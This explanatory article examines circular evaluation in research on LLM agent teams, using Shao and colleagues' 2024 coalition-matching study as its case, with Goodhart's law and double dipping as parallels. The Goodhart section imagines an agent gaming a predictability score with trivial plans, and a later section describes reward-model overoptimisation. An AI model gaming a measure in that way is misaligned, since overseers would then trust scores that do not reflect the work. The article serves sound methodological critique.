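# Circular evaluation of cooperation among AI agents: scoring a method on the objective it optimises

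## How AI agents are matched into teams and how the result is scored

Circular evaluation means reporting the quantity that a method optimises, or something computed from it, as evidence that the method reached a further goal. For example, a teacher might drill a class on one past chemistry paper and then cite the marks on that same paper as proof that the students understand chemistry, even though the marks would have risen whether or not they understood it.

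Circular evaluation also occurs in research on teams of AI agents. Researchers build a method that sorts agents into teams by some quantity, such as how well the agents predict one another. They then measure the same quantity in the finished teams, find that it has gone up, and report that the agents now cooperate better. Shao and colleagues did this in 2024 with language models that wrote code and held debates. Their study is a good example because it gives the method in formulas, so readers can check which numbers are used to calculate others. It also reports pass rates and win rates, which are measured separately from the matching.

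### Agents, coalitions and stability

A language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to take actions and exchange messages in a task, such as writing a file or sending instructions to another agent. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe an agent by its underlying model, its configuration and its capability profile. The configuration consists of the instructions the agent starts from and a "temperature" setting that controls how random its output is. The capability profile is a list of scores between 0 and 1 for skills such as mathematics or factual recall. Two agents that run on the same model can behave differently because their instructions differ.

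A coalition is a group of agents that work together on a task, and a partition assigns every agent to exactly one coalition. Game theorists model how partitions form as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to, regardless of how the other agents are grouped. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, apply the model to both humans and machines. A "preference" here is only a ranking. A language model's ranking may come from its answer when asked which team it would join, or from a formula that a designer applies to its outputs.

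A partition is stable when no agent (or pair, or group) prefers to leave its coalition for another available one. Researchers use several versions, which differ in who may leave and who may object:

- Nash stability: no single agent would rather join another coalition or work alone, whatever the other agents think of the move.
- Individual stability: a move only counts if it leaves no member of the receiving coalition worse off, so fewer moves can upset the partition.
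- Core stability: no group of agents can break away together and all do better.

A matching of agents into teams of two is usually called stable if no two agents prefer each other to their present partners. For example, three agents, A, B and C, might be available for a job with room for two. Each would rather work than sit out. Each has tried to predict what the other two would do, and an error of 0 means a perfect prediction.

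| | Error about A | Error about B | Error about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's predictions | – | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B's predictions | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| C's predictions | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |

Suppose each agent prefers the partner it predicts best. Then A prefers B, B prefers A, and C prefers B. If the designer pairs C with either A or B, the pairing is unstable because A and B would both rather work together. Only the pairing of A and B is stable. C would rather work with B, but B has no reason to switch.

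A small change to the errors can leave no stable matching. If A prefers B, B prefers C and C prefers A, every possible pair contains an agent who would rather work with the one left out, and that agent would accept. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists when the agents are split into two groups and every match takes one from each. They also gave a procedure for finding one. Members of one group propose to their favourites, and members of the other keep the best offer so far and reject the rest. Those rejected propose to their next choice, and this continues until nobody has a proposal left to make.

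Stability depends on whether agents would leave their teams, not on how well they work. Guo and colleagues give a small example with three agents, each strong in a different skill. They value a coalition by taking the best score any member has in each skill, averaging these scores, and subtracting a coordination cost that grows faster than the size of the group. A pair scores 0.21, or about 0.10 per agent. All three together cover more skills but score only 0.07, or about 0.02 per agent, because the added coordination cost exceeds the gain. Applying the same formula to each agent working alone gives between 0.30 and 0.34, so the only Nash-stable partition is three teams of one, with no cooperation.

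Guo and colleagues also observe that a language model may choose one team when asked and another when asked again. They say that stability depends mainly on whether an agent makes the same choice each time. An agent that consistently picks a worse coalition still helps keep the partition stable, whereas changing answers destabilise it even when the agent's values are sound.

### Objectives and metrics

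*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to engineering practice at Google, defines a metric as a number that one cares about, whether or not anything optimises it directly, and an objective as a metric that the algorithm is designed to optimise. Every objective is therefore also a metric, and a table of results can list it beside metrics that the method did not optimise without showing which is which.

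In the three-agent example, the objective is the prediction error, which the matching tries to minimise. Whether A and B finish the job is a separate metric, and the matching uses no information about it.

Zinkevich advises engineers to choose a simple, easily observed objective as a stand-in for what they really want. He also reports that most metrics tend to rise together early in a project. For example, a team that optimises a website for clicks will probably also see people spend more time there. So it is reasonable to hope that agents who predict each other well will also work well together. But he also warns against confusing the objective with "the ultimate health of the system".

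### Orders of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Its order is the number of layers in that reasoning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define the orders one on top of another:

- An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings and picks whatever action looks best.
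- An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner is of order 0, predicts the partner's action on that basis, and picks the action that fits best with the prediction.
- An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner is of order 1, and so is busy predicting it in turn.

The definition has no highest order, but Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, partly because studies suggest that people seldom go higher.

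More layers do not always help. Mu and colleagues give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road. If each predicts the other and swerves, they may swerve to the same side and collide. They also tested this with a game in which two agents choose simultaneously between two options and score only if they choose differently. In the version where each agent could see its partner's previous choice, pairs whose orders differed by one scored 75 points, the maximum. Pairs of the same order scored 0, as did pairs of orders 0 and 2.

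Two years earlier, Shao and colleagues had found that agents of order 2 often scored as less cooperative than agents of order 1, at least on the study's own measure. They proposed fixing this by matching the agents into better teams. Mu and colleagues name this idea of matching partners by order among the main inspirations for their own work.

### How the 2024 study forms its teams

The main experiment uses MetaGPT, a framework in which language-model agents play roles in a small software company. One agent is the project manager and four are engineers. They work for five rounds on problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that come with tests. The researchers gave the manager a theory of mind of order 1 or order 2 and compared teams with and without their matching method.

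1. The manager predicts what the engineers will do. Its prompt states which order of theory of mind it has and asks it to fill in a form with the predicted actions, an explanation and an instruction for the engineers. A manager of order 1 does this once. A manager of order 2 does it a second time, predicting how the engineers will respond to its first instruction and then writing a new one.
2. The engineers act, and the method compares what they did with what the manager predicted. The distance between the two is the prediction error.
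3. The manager ranks the engineers. It prefers an engineer whose error is within a set tolerance to one whose error exceeds it. Where two engineers are level on this count, it prefers the one with the higher ability score for the task. The researchers suggest taking that score from tests, from expert knowledge or from performance on relevant tasks.
4. The method computes a stable matching from these rankings, and the manager works with the coalition that results.
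5. If a prediction error later exceeds the tolerance, the method matches the agents again.

In one of the study's printed examples of these predictions, the task is to program the puzzle game 2048. The order-1 manager predicts that the engineers will need to learn the rules, design the game logic and the interface, and write the code, and it tells them to do these things in turn. The order-2 manager first predicts that they will split the work into small components and tells them to start with the basic structure. It then predicts that they will refine that structure, and finally tells them to concentrate on merging tiles and keeping score. Shao and colleagues label the first manager's instruction good cooperative behaviour and the second's overthinking.

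In symbols, write *i* for the predicting agent, *k* for its order of theory of mind and *j* for the agent it predicts. Let *a* be the action that *j* takes, and *b* the action that *i* expected. The prediction error is then

$$A_{i,j}^{k} = \lVert b_i^{k}(a_j) - a_j \rVert$$

The double bars stand for some measure of distance between the two. The study calls this distance the belief-action alignment score. The name can mislead because a high score means poor alignment, and so a bad prediction. The tolerance, ε, is a fixed number.

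In the programming experiment, the researchers vary only the manager's theory of mind, and the manager selects the coalition's members. On that description, the stable matching is close to a shortlist of the engineers the manager can predict, with ties broken by skill.

### The two internal scores

Shao and colleagues report two numbers about how well the agents cooperate. The first is the fraction of trust members, or FTM. An engineer counts as a trust member if the manager's error about that engineer is within the tolerance. FTM is the share of the other agents who pass:

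$$\mathrm{FTM}_i^{k} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\left(A_{i,j}^{k} \le \varepsilon\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of agents, and the symbol in front of the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 when it is false. With one manager and four engineers, *n* is 5. Suppose the tolerance is 0.3 and the manager's errors about the four engineers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Two of the four errors are within the tolerance, so FTM is 50 per cent. According to the study, a higher FTM indicates better cooperation.

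The other number is the average coalition lifetime, which the study uses as its measure of stability. A coalition's lifetime is the number of rounds it lasts before an error above the tolerance causes a re-matching. If a run produces *m* coalitions with lifetimes *l*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} l_c$$

A run of five rounds with no re-matching scores 5. A single re-matching splits the run into two coalitions whose lifetimes add up to five rounds, so the average lifetime, which is the score, falls to 2.5. The score is the same whether the re-matching comes after the first round or the fourth, so it doesn't show when a team split up.

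Both scores draw on the same two ingredients as the matching itself:

| Part of the study | What it does | Use of the error and the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ranks engineers for the coalition | Puts errors within ε above errors that exceed ε |
| Re-matching | Decides when to form a new coalition | Acts when an error exceeds ε |
| FTM | Scores cooperation | Counts errors within ε |
| Coalition lifetime | Scores stability | Counts rounds until an error exceeds ε |

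The same comparison appears in all four rows of the last column. It guides the method in the first two rows and scores the result in the last two. Neither score takes account of the code that the engineers write or whether one agent helped another. The tolerance alone could determine both scores. If ε is high enough, every engineer is a trust member, FTM is 100 per cent, no error causes a re-matching, and each coalition lasts all five rounds, without any agent acting differently.

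### What the scores came to

The researchers tested five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, GLM-4 from the Chinese company Zhipu, Llama 3 70B from Meta, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced all of them, so the pattern matters here more than the absolute values, which are a poor guide to current systems. Each cell below gives FTM in round 1 and then in round 5, in per cent.

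| Model and manager's order | HumanEval, no matching | HumanEval, matching | MBPP, no matching | MBPP, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, order 1 | 62.5, 51.75 | 81, 77.75 | 44.25, 35.75 | 95.25, 92.75 |
| GPT-3.5, order 2 | 50, 48 | 76.25, 80.75 | 31.25, 35.75 | 92, 93 |
| GLM-4, order 1 | 65.5, 63.25 | 83.25, 84 | 83.14, 85.17 | 91.02, 91.67 |
| GLM-4, order 2 | 63.25, 60.75 | 83.25, 91 | 81.98, 86.34 | 88.28, 93.66 |
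| Gemini 1.5, order 1 | 75, 84.72 | 88.89, 89.29 | 65.74, 66.67 | 80.77, 86.36 |
| Gemini 1.5, order 2 | 80.56, 80.56 | 88.64, 95 | 60.58, 66.67 | 81.25, 92.5 |
| Claude 3, order 1 | 67.76, 67.11 | 94.23, 91.07 | 57.64, 48.61 | 58.82, 64.68 |
| Claude 3, order 2 | 63.82, 57.24 | 93.75, 95.45 | 52.78, 54.37 | 60.71, 68.18 |

Llama 3 behaved much like the other models. With an order-2 manager on HumanEval, it scored 73.53 without matching and 97.5 with matching in the last round.

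FTM is higher with matching in all forty such comparisons in the study, which cover both benchmarks, both orders, both rounds and all five models. The gain varies widely. On MBPP in round 1, matching adds almost 61 points for GPT-3.5 with an order-2 manager, but little more than one point for Claude 3 with an order-1 manager.

Shao and colleagues also conclude that, without matching, agents of order 2 cooperate less than agents of order 1, perhaps because they overthink and expect conflict. The HumanEval results mostly support this, with order 1 ahead in nine of the ten comparisons. On MBPP, however, order 1 is ahead by round 5 for only one of the five models, Llama 3, while two models are level and two favour order 2. The researchers nevertheless present the MBPP results as further support. They also conclude that, with matching, order 2 overtakes order 1. This conclusion has stronger support,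 since in round 5 the order-2 manager has the higher FTM in nine of the ten comparisons and ties in the tenth.

Coalitions lasted an average of 3.4 rounds out of 5 with order-1 managers and 3.6 with order-2 managers on HumanEval, and 3.7 and 4.0 on MBPP. If the lifetimes within a run add up to five rounds, the 4.0 average means that at least three in five of those runs had no re-matching, because a run with any re-matching averages 2.5 rounds or less.

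The debate experiment produced a similar internal measure from far less data. Each side had three debaters, and the method chose two from the affirmative side to speak. The study reports that cooperation between the order-1 and order-2 debaters rose from 9.1 per cent in the first round to 18.2 per cent in the fifth, which it interprets as a sign that the matching fosters cooperation. The researchers ran the debate eleven times, and these percentages equal one and two debates out of eleven, so the increase may well reflect a single extra debate.

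### What the paper leaves unclear

The study expands the abbreviation FTM in two ways. It first defines FTM as the fraction of trust members, with the formula given above. When it presents the results, it calls FTM the "Frequency of Team Matching", which sounds like a different quantity, a count of how often the manager and the engineers end up on a team together. It gives no formula for such a count.

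The notation also contains a slip. The FTM formula requires a separate error for each engineer, but the paper then defines the error as an average over all of them. Under that definition, all the engineers would pass or fail together, so FTM for a given problem could only be 0 or 100 per cent. The researchers surely meant a separate error for each engineer.

The formula for FTM divides by all the other agents, but the paper does not specify whether the matched condition counts only the members of the coalition. In the earlier example, the manager has errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.3, so the matching keeps the first two engineers. If only coalition members count, FTM rises from 50 to 100 per cent though nobody has changed, but if all four engineers count, it stays at 50. On the second reading, a higher score would require better predictions or different conduct from the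 engineers, which would be a more interesting result.

The published numbers don't settle whether the score counts engineers that the method has dropped. In the definition of lifetime, the initial coalition includes all the agents, so one would expect the matched and unmatched conditions to start with equal scores. But for GPT-3.5 on MBPP with an order-1 manager, they score 95.25 and 44.25 in the first round. The easiest explanation is that the method had already dropped the unpredictable engineers and left them out of the count. However, every GPT-3.5 value in the matched condition is a multiple of a quarter of a percentage point. An average over a hundred problems and four engineers would give such multiples, whereas an average that included coalitions of three mostly would not. This arithmetic is suggestive at best.

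Shao and colleagues write that their method maintains more stable coalitions than the original MetaGPT, but their table has a dash in place of MetaGPT's stability score, so the two can't be compared. It is unclear what that score could be, because a coalition's lifetime ends when the method matches the agents again, and the original MetaGPT has no matching step. Taken literally, the formula would treat MetaGPT's team as never breaking up and give it five rounds out of five, a higher score than any matched team in the study.

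Finally, when a predicted action and a real one are both paragraphs of English, the distance between them has no obvious measure. The definition only calls for a distance metric. An arithmetic example in the appendix suggests that, at least there, the agents supply the number themselves. A man travels at 14 km/h in the direction of a 2.5 km/h current, and the problem asks for his speed against it. One agent, of order 1, subtracts the current once and answers 11.5. Another, of order 2, subtracts it twice and gets the right answer, 9. Outside a coalition, the first agent says it is confident in its own approach and gives its colleague's answer a belief value of 0.2. Inside a coalition, it raises the value to 0.5, saying that it does not fully understand the colleague's idea but that the colleague might be right and many rounds remain for discussion. Shao and colleagues count this as an improvement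 in the alignment score. The appendix does not report that the first agent went on to correct its answer.

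## Why a score on the optimised objective cannot show success

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation*, found a higher fraction of trust members (FTM) with matching than without it, and took this to demonstrate that matching promotes cooperation. The numbers may be accurate, and the agents may cooperate better with matching, but the higher FTM is almost no evidence that they do.

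The argument applies to any method that maximises a score J. In the 2024 study, J measures how well the manager predicts its engineers.

1. From the teams available, the method picks those that score highest on J.
2. The researchers then report J for the teams it picked.
3. So the reported J would have gone up whether or not the agents cooperate better.
4. A result favours a hypothesis only if the result is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.
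5. So the rise in J does not favour the hypothesis that the agents cooperate better.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that a team can score high on J without cooperating. If only cooperation could raise J, a high score would be excellent evidence of cooperation. But agents can also be predictable without cooperating. An engineer agent that answers every request with the same template is very predictable, and so is one that always ignores its manager.

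Step 4 is what statisticians call the law of likelihood. A smoke alarm that sounds all day, whether or not there is a fire, is not evidence of a fire. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses the same idea to define a circular analysis as one that gives a model a test it would almost always pass, and then accepts the model because it passed. Rubinov links this to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's requirement, "bad evidence, no test".

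### How much a rise in J is worth

In practice a rise in J is rarely certain, so it may carry a little information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that J rises in 99 per cent of cases where cooperation has improved and in 97 per cent of cases where it hasn't. Suppose also that an outside measure, such as the number of tests the team's code passes, rises in 70 per cent and 20 per cent of those cases respectively. The likelihood ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, measures how strongly a rise favours better cooperation. It is about 1.02 for J and 3.5 for the outside measure.

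| Result | Chance if cooperation improved | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| J rises | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| The outside measure rises | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

A reader who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that cooperation had improved would raise that estimate to 50.5 per cent after a rise in J, and to 78 per cent after a rise in the outside measure. The outside measure is better evidence even though it misses three in ten real improvements.

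Repeating the comparison doesn't help much. FTM was higher with matching in all forty of Shao and colleagues' comparisons. If these were independent and each had a ratio of 1.02, their combined ratio would be about 2.3, still less than the ratio for the single outside result. But they aren't independent, because they reuse the same five models and two collections of problems.

J can rise without better cooperation for three reasons: the metric may restate the selection rule, the method may have selected scores that were high by chance, or optimising J may have made it a worse measure of cooperation. Each problem has a different remedy.

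### A metric that restates the selection rule

If a club admits only people taller than 180 cm, we know without measuring its members that they are all taller than 180 cm. A high FTM score is almost as predictable, because FTM counts the same kind of engineer that the matching favours.

Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, studied the same mistake in models that predict labels from data. In one example, intensive care doctors grade liver function from 0 to 4 using only the level of bilirubin in the blood. A level up to 1.2 gives a 0, a level above 11.9 gives a 4, and fixed thresholds separate the grades in between. They trained a neural network on 45 clinical measurements, including bilirubin, and it graded new cases with 98.1 per cent accuracy, but it had only learned to reproduce the thresholds.

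They also devised a test for this kind of circularity. It has two steps:

1. Fit a simple model to each combination of inputs, with a separate curve for each input's contribution, and find the simplest model that reproduces the labels almost perfectly.
2. Add the remaining inputs and check whether their curves flatten to zero.

If both steps succeed, the inputs in the simplest model are the ones that define the label.

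Hagmann and Riezler tried the test on a search for older patents relevant to a new one. The compilers of the data had derived the relevance labels from citations that were also in the data. A neural network with access to the citations reached 100 per cent on F1, a score that penalises both missed patents and false alarms. When the researchers set the citations to zero, its score fell to 0 per cent. A network trained without citations reached 75.9 per cent. The last score is the useful one because it measures how well the patents' text predicts their relevance.

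The network got its perfect score on 500 searches it had never seen, so testing on new data doesn't solve this problem. The same test applied to FTM would pick out the prediction errors, because FTM can be calculated exactly from them once the tolerance is fixed. Information about the quality of the code or about who helped whom would add nothing.

In medicine this mistake is called incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it occurs when the test under evaluation forms part of the standard used to judge it, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of researchers who ask whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it partly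 determines the outcome it is meant to predict. The mistake can be common. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of research on a blood test for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of 18 studies a rival test was also part of the standard for diagnosing the infection.

Suppose a firm checks whether its entrance test predicts good work by asking supervisors to rate the people it hired. If the supervisors have seen the test results, those results may influence their ratings and make the test seem to predict performance better than it does. Personnel psychologists call this criterion contamination.

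### Selection among noisy scores

A score can also rise because the method picked teams that were lucky when it measured them. Suppose a manager has a pool of 100 engineers and predicts 50 of them correctly 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 correctly 20 per cent of the time. In a typical round it predicts 40 of the easy engineers and 10 of the hard ones correctly, so its score without matching is 50 per cent.

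The method keeps only the 50 engineers whom the manager predicted correctly this round. The new team scores 100 per cent on this round because the method left out everyone the manager predicted wrongly. In the next round, the manager correctly predicts 32 of the 40 easy engineers (80 per cent) and 2 of the 10 hard ones (20 per cent), so the team scores 34 out of 50, or 68 per cent.

The same-round score rose by 50 points, but 32 of them disappear on a second measurement. The other 18 are a real gain, but only in predictability. The team now contains a larger share of engineers whom the manager predicts well, and every number in the example would be the same whether those engineers were the best colleagues in the pool or the worst.

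The split between artefact and real gain depends on how much the engineers differ:

| How often the manager is right | No matching | Matched, same round | Matched, next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent for every engineer | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 per cent for half, 20 per cent for half | 50 | 100 | 68 |
| Always for half, never for half | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The same-round score is 100 per cent in every row, including the one where matching achieves nothing at all. In general, let *p* be the chance that the manager predicts a given engineer correctly, let μ be the average of *p* over the pool and σ² its variance, and suppose that luck in one round doesn't affect the next. The expected score in the next round is then

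$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

In the example μ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.09, which gives 0.68.

A matched team should therefore have to beat 68 per cent, the next-round score that selection alone produces, rather than the unmatched team's 50. A score of 68 would not show that any agent had changed. Rubinov recommends testing a supposed discovery against a model that already includes what is known, since almost anything looks impressive beside a weak alternative.

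If FTM leaves out the engineers whom the method dropped, the example applies to it directly. If FTM includes them, the score in the example stays at 50 per cent in both rounds, and selection can't raise it. Any rise would then reflect a real change, but not necessarily an increase in cooperation. A manager could also predict the engineers better by giving orders so detailed that the engineers had nothing left to decide.

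The published figures show that FTM doesn't simply restate the selection rule. A team of only engineers within the tolerance would score exactly 100 per cent on the round that selected them, but matched teams scored between 58.82 and 98.53 per cent. So the researchers must have scored some teams on later predictions, allowed some engineers outside the tolerance into coalitions, or counted engineers who weren't in the coalition.

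Selection can even make the score rise from round to round. Suppose that after the second round the method drops the 16 engineers whom the manager got wrong and keeps the other 34, of whom 32 are easy to predict. The expected score in the third round is then about 76 per cent, up from 68, though no agent has learned anything. In the 2024 study, FTM was higher in round 5 than in round 1 for 17 of the 20 matched combinations of model, benchmark and order. Shao and colleagues suggest that stable coalitions let order-2 managers fully use their ability to take others' perspectives. Repeated filtering would produce the same pattern if FTM counts only coalition members and dropped engineers stay out. On MBPP, FTM also rose in eight of the ten combinations without matching, so the rise on that benchmark may have little to do with matching.

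In neuroscience, "double dipping" means using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how badly this can mislead. Volunteers in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to pick out the points in one brain region that responded differently across conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on the brain activity at those points in half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It seemed to identify both the kind of object and the judgement the volunteer was making, each with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

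The researchers then fed random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. When they stopped using the test runs to choose the points, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance (50 per cent). On the real data, accuracy for the judgement also dropped to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object dropped to about 75 per cent and remained statistically significant. The two findings had looked equally strong, although the one for the judgement was entirely an artefact and the one for the kind of object was real but inflated.

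Stricter statistics at the selection stage did not remove the bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. They located the region by a rigorous comparison of A with D, then compared A with B inside it. The response to A was significantly stronger than the response to B in 20 of 100 runs, where a sound test would have given about 5 such results. Of the 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this flaw. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the flawed analysis and the distortion may be small.

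Scoring a method on data that was used to build it can also greatly inflate the score. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers to Psychiatric Imaging Data* describes a simulation with 160 samples, each containing 20,000 random numbers, and arbitrary labels that no classifier could predict better than chance. Using all the samples to choose the most promising numbers produced an accuracy of 91 per cent. Using only the training samples to choose them produced between 45 and 56 per cent.

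Researchers can sometimes use the same data more than once. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that a rule against doing so is wrong as a general claim, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept reuse when the result would be statistically independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. Researchers therefore have to ask how likely the result would have been without a real effect, rather than just count how often the data were used.

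### Goodhart's law

Measuring again removes luck, but not a lasting difference between what a method optimises and what its designers want. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

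*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the authorities in Hanoi under French rule paid a bounty for rat tails to get rid of the city's rats. The catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they would breed and supply more tails. Even an accurate count of the tails therefore could not show whether the city had fewer rats.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways in which this happens, and each could affect teams chosen for predictability:

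- Regressional: the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so choosing by it also favours things unrelated to the goal. A basketball coach who recruits by height alone will pass over better players who are shorter. A manager who recruits by predictability may get engineers who are predictable because they do very little.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Fairly predictable engineers may be easy to work with, while a perfectly predictable one may return the same file whatever the task.
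- Causal: the measure and the goal go together because something else causes both. Engineers may be predictable and helpful on a task because it is easy, but choosing the predictable ones won't make the next task any easier.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the measure, as the rat catchers did. An agent that had learned that predictability kept it on the team might announce a trivial plan and carry it out to the letter.

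The harm from optimising a measure depends on how it differs from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They model optimisation by considering only cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, then raising *m*.

In one of their cases, the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy, and *c* their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. For high thresholds, the average value of the goal is then approximately

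$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

If *a* is 3, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, each one-point increase in the threshold raises the goal by about three quarters of a point. The correlation between measure and goal still falls towards zero among the selected cases, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

In another case, extreme values are far commoner for the discrepancy than for the goal, and the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is smallest. The average value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises:

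$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{s-1}$$

Here η is the smallest possible discrepancy, and *s* describes how quickly large discrepancies become rare. If *s* is 3, doubling the threshold in the strong form cuts the average value of the goal to a quarter. In the weak form, the goal levels off below its maximum.

Raising the threshold guarantees that *M* rises in all of these cases. A table that reports only *M* therefore looks the same whether a method advances its goal or ruins it. The benign form shows that optimising a stand-in can be sensible, but finding out whether a case is benign requires measuring the goal separately.

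### Objections

Optimisers can fail. Programs have bugs, searches get stuck, and a pool of agents may contain no team that scores well. This is why the invented chances above were 0.99 and 0.97 and not 1. A rise in J is therefore evidence that the optimiser worked, which makes J useful as a sanity check. For the rise to be good evidence of cooperation, the optimiser would have to fail much more often when the agents don't cooperate. If it failed half the time in such cases, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99 to 0.5, or about 2. A defender of FTM could check for this by adapting Kriegeskorte and colleagues' test with random numbers. The defender would run the matching on agents that have no means of helping one another and see whether FTM still rises.

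Sometimes the objective is the goal. If Shao and colleagues claimed only that their managers end up with engineers they can predict, FTM computed on fresh predictions would be a reasonable way to show it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* makes a similar distinction in dentistry. Developers of software that looks for a disease at the root of the tooth check it against experts' readings of the same X-rays. The review accepts this check if they claim only that the software finds dark areas on X-rays, but objects when they describe the agreement as detecting the disease. If cooperation were likewise defined as being predictable to one's manager, the claim that matching improves cooperation would be safe, but engineers who obstruct their manager in the same way every day would count as cooperative.

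A more practical reply is that predictability and cooperation usually go together, much as Zinkevich found that most metrics rise together early in a project. If they do, matching probably helps. But that conclusion rests on an earlier observation that the two go together, which someone could only have made by measuring cooperation separately. The observation also comes from teams that nobody had selected for predictability, and under Goodhart's law, such selection can weaken the link.

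Researchers can and should also score their teams on fresh rounds. In the example with 100 engineers, this removes the 32 points of luck and leaves the 18 points of real gain. Coalition lifetime, the study's other internal score, already does this partly, because a coalition survives only if later predictions also fall within the tolerance. In the example, an engineer picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of passing in the next round, and one whom the manager has just predicted correctly has a 68 per cent chance. So a long lifetime suggests that the matching found engineers who stay predictable. But neither lifetime nor a fresh FTM score is a better measure of cooperation, just as 500 new searches didn't help Hagmann and Riezler's network once it had the citations.

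In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and researchers routinely report the reward it earns. That reward can show success when it measures the goal itself, as when the reward is a video game score and the claim is that the agent scores highly. Testing the agent on new games guards against luck. The reward is not enough when it stands in for something else, such as the quality of a written answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model could learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that model would then raise the reward by producing longer answers that are no better. The study therefore tracks a separate "gold" score alongside the reward.

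## What such a score can show: the sanity check

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they built a thing as specified, from validation, which checks whether it serves its purpose. For example, a town might order a water filter to stop people falling ill, and specify that it must remove all particles larger than five microns. Engineers verify the filter by checking the filtered water for such particles. They validate it by finding out whether fewer people fall ill. The filter could pass the first test and fail the second if the illness came from dissolved lead.

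A score on the objective can verify that a method does what it was designed to do. In the study by Shao and colleagues, the fraction of trust members (FTM) and the coalition lifetime can show whether the matching found predictable engineers and kept them together, but not whether it improves cooperation.

### Why a failure tells more than a pass

If FTM had not risen with matching, the researchers would have had good reason to suspect that the matching had failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a working optimiser raises its score in 99 per cent of trials and a broken one raises it by luck in 30 per cent. A trial without a rise is then 70 times as likely with a broken optimiser as with a working one (70 per cent against 1 per cent). A trial with a rise is only 3.3 times as likely with a working optimiser as with a broken one (99 per cent against 30 per cent). A failure is therefore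 much stronger evidence about the optimiser than a pass.

A pass also helps researchers interpret their other tests. Suppose teams write no better code with matching than without it. If FTM rose, the researchers have learned that more predictable teammates didn't help with this task. They can't conclude that if FTM didn't rise, because the method never made teammates more predictable. Psychologists use "manipulation checks" for the same reason. Before asking whether a sad film changes how people spend money, they check that it made the viewers sad.

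### Checking against an exact answer

A sanity check is most useful when researchers calculate the right answer separately from the optimiser. Vernon-Bido and Collins did this in *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games Using Agent-Based Modeling* (2021) for a program that sorts players into coalitions. Each player starts with up to nine left gloves and up to nine right gloves. A coalition earns one point for every pair it can make, and its members share the points equally. The program should find a partition in the core, the set of partitions that no group would break away from.

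The program repeatedly picks a change at random, such as merging two coalitions or moving one player, and makes the change if the players it checks would gain. A second program finds the core by brute force, comparing every possible partition with every coalition that might break away from it. Vernon-Bido and Collins generated ten games for each group size from three to nine players and ran the first program 50 times on each game. It reached the core in 3,363 of 3,500 runs, or 96.1 per cent, while an older program reached it in 69 per cent.

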